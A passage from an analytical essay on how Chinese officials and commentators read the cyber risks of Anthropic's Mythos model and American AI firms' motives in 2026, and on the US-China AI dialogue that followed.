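Only Zhou clearly went beyond what the public evidence supported. Chen's warning was close to what China's rivals were telling their own citizens. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. The US government was the one most able to find out what Mythos could do, so poor visibility doesn't seem to explain Chen's conclusion.

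Both warnings may have been premature. Martin said in mid-September that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June but that attacks had not risen in proportion. By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was complaining about cyberattacks that used "dangerous" Chinese AI models.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, only one of which involved Mythos or another model of its class. The report leaves out misuse that Anthropic missed. It would also leave out anything an American agency did with permission, so a Chinese analyst worried about such use would learn little from it.

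Martin describes another case from the same report, in which a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search for unknown flaws and found several in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Their work suggests that Zhou had a point about cheap cyberattacks, but it may not support his view of who would carry them out.

The ministry's secret estimates could be much higher than Chen's article suggests, since a spy chief would be unlikely to publish his worst fears about a weakness in China's power grid, or they could be much lower. American analysts had the same problem in 1984, when they had to decide whether Soviet talk of war reflected real fear or was propaganda. On the public record, though, it would be wrong to call the Chinese government's view of Mythos inflated.

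### How Chinese readers see American AI companies

Chinese observers seem to have been less accurate about Anthropic's motives. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, by Zhang (2026) of the newsletter ChinaTalk, finds that political analysts in Beijing use company finances and opinion polls to explain what American companies do. The analysts read the same posts and papers as their American counterparts but look in them for a coordinated plot against China. Zhang thinks they miss how sincerely many Americans hold their beliefs about AI and how much those Americans argue with each other.

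At a conference in Seoul that summer, Zhang told a Chinese attendee that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants democracies to stay ahead because he thinks AI will multiply national power. The attendee, who had worked around AI for years, thought this was too simple to be the real reason.

The Chinese press offered other reasons. On 14 May, while President Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published a paper urging Washington to do more to slow Chinese AI. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the official newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, called the timing inexplicable. In September another state newspaper, the *Global Times*, quoted Liu Shaoshan of an AI institute in Shenzhen, who suggested that Amodei wanted to protect his company from free Chinese models (summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance*, 2026).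 This is a reasonable suspicion about any company that asks its government to restrain its competitors, and several Americans shared it.

These readings can push a Chinese estimate in opposite directions. If Anthropic's warnings are advertising, its models are probably less dangerous than it says. Zhang found Chinese commenters who were tired of Amodei's talk of disaster, and notes that Chinese observers stayed sceptical when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic frightened many Americans in September. But if the company is part of a plot, every model it withholds looks like a weapon. An analyst who accepts both readings could easily underestimate what American AI can do and overestimate how hostile its makers' plans are.

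The second fear can be intense. On 13 September, the day Chen's article appeared, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a blog post about living with AI more capable than people. He wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The comparison is outrageous, but the post spread widely and most of the comments Zhang read supported it.

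Liu also thought he had to join the race, because if he stopped, other companies would build the same things. The physicists who worked on the American bomb had reasoned similarly about Germany. However, Liu is one engineer, and his answer to the danger was to publish powerful models for everyone.

Xiao's research on AlphaGo, cited by Patell and Guest, shows that Chinese suspicion of a link between American companies and their government predates Mythos. Mythos gave Chinese military writers far better grounds for that suspicion than AlphaGo, which only played Go. Anthropic was briefing officials on the model's offensive uses, and in June the government showed that it could cut off access with a single order. Anthropic spent the following weeks trying to restore access, which showed that the company and the government were at odds, but readers who already suspected collusion might not give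 that much weight.

### From suspicion to talks

The two governments had agreed to talk about AI before any of the Chinese statements above. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed that, during Trump's visit in May, the leaders decided to open a dialogue between their governments. The American account was more specific. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Bessent speaking of a protocol to keep such models away from non-state groups, which each country could want even if it completely distrusted the other.

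Few people expected much from the September summit. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and nothing on what China wanted most, access to technology and looser export controls. This prediction was roughly right. Both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. In the official texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American side refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese side refers simply to AI.

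Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, which may matter more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

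On 10 November, Bessent described the purpose as preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before releasing them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

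None of this would let China see an unreleased American model. Learning how a laboratory tests its models does not reveal how well the models performed. An incident channel would be useful after an accident like OpenAI's in July, but an attacker could also describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident. The agreement about human control is just as hard to verify from outside, and it wouldn't stop a human from ordering an attack.

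Access to Mythos widened slightly on 6 October, when Anthropic began letting qualified security professionals apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, under three levels of access. It is hard to say how much Mythos contributed to the talks, because the governments were also concerned about trade, chips and many other AI incidents.

China's known response consisted of guidance on AI risks, attempts to build an equivalent, preparations for economic retaliation, and diplomacy. None of the reports describes a threat to attack Anthropic or its data centres, the kind of strike that some American strategists have predicted, though China did not lack the means. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. China would not announce covert sabotage or theft, so the public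 record can't rule either out. If the White House was right about the group that got into Mythos, the response also included espionage.

### A country with other priorities

Chinese leaders may have shown this restraint because they do not believe they are in a race that one side will win for good. The government's main AI programme, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services, administration and international cooperation. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the programme and translates the opening of Chen's article. Even in that article, which is about security threats, the minister calls for an "application-oriented approach".

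Investment seems to follow the same pattern. Asia Times quotes a commentator named Zhu, who thinks American investors bet on a few companies with the best models while Chinese investment goes to factories and specialised uses. A factory owner can measure the return, because fewer faulty products and stoppages mean more profit.

Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. This also suggests that China did not expect to lose everything to an American AGI within two or three years, since a government that did would presumably buy every chip it could get rather than put self-reliance first. Bessent had an interest in making American policy look successful, but he seems unlikely to have invented the shortage of orders.

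Other evidence suggests that China is racing to build the most advanced models. Chen also called AI the main arena of global technological competition and wanted to mobilise the whole country's resources for it. DeepSeek is interested in designing its own chips, and Liu's post sounds like it was written by someone who is definitely racing. Chinese leaders could be pursuing useful applications and the most advanced models at the same time, in which case outsiders would see AI being used in factories before they saw the models.

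China may also feel less threatened because it expects to catch up. Clément Delangue, who heads the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has said that China could overtake the United States in AI. By late June, less than three months after the Mythos announcement, 360 was presenting its own versions, though a company's launch is poor evidence that they matched Mythos. Bessent, however, thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If leaders in Beijing expect the American lead to disappear soon, they have little reason to risk a war over it.

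The same prospect may worry Washington more, which matters if Burdette and Demelash are right that the leading state is more likely to attack. American officials already describe Chinese progress as a danger in itself. In the interview where he praised the agreement with Xi, Bessent also called a continued American lead the best defence against Chinese models. New American restrictions on AI chips were already testing the truce by then, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).
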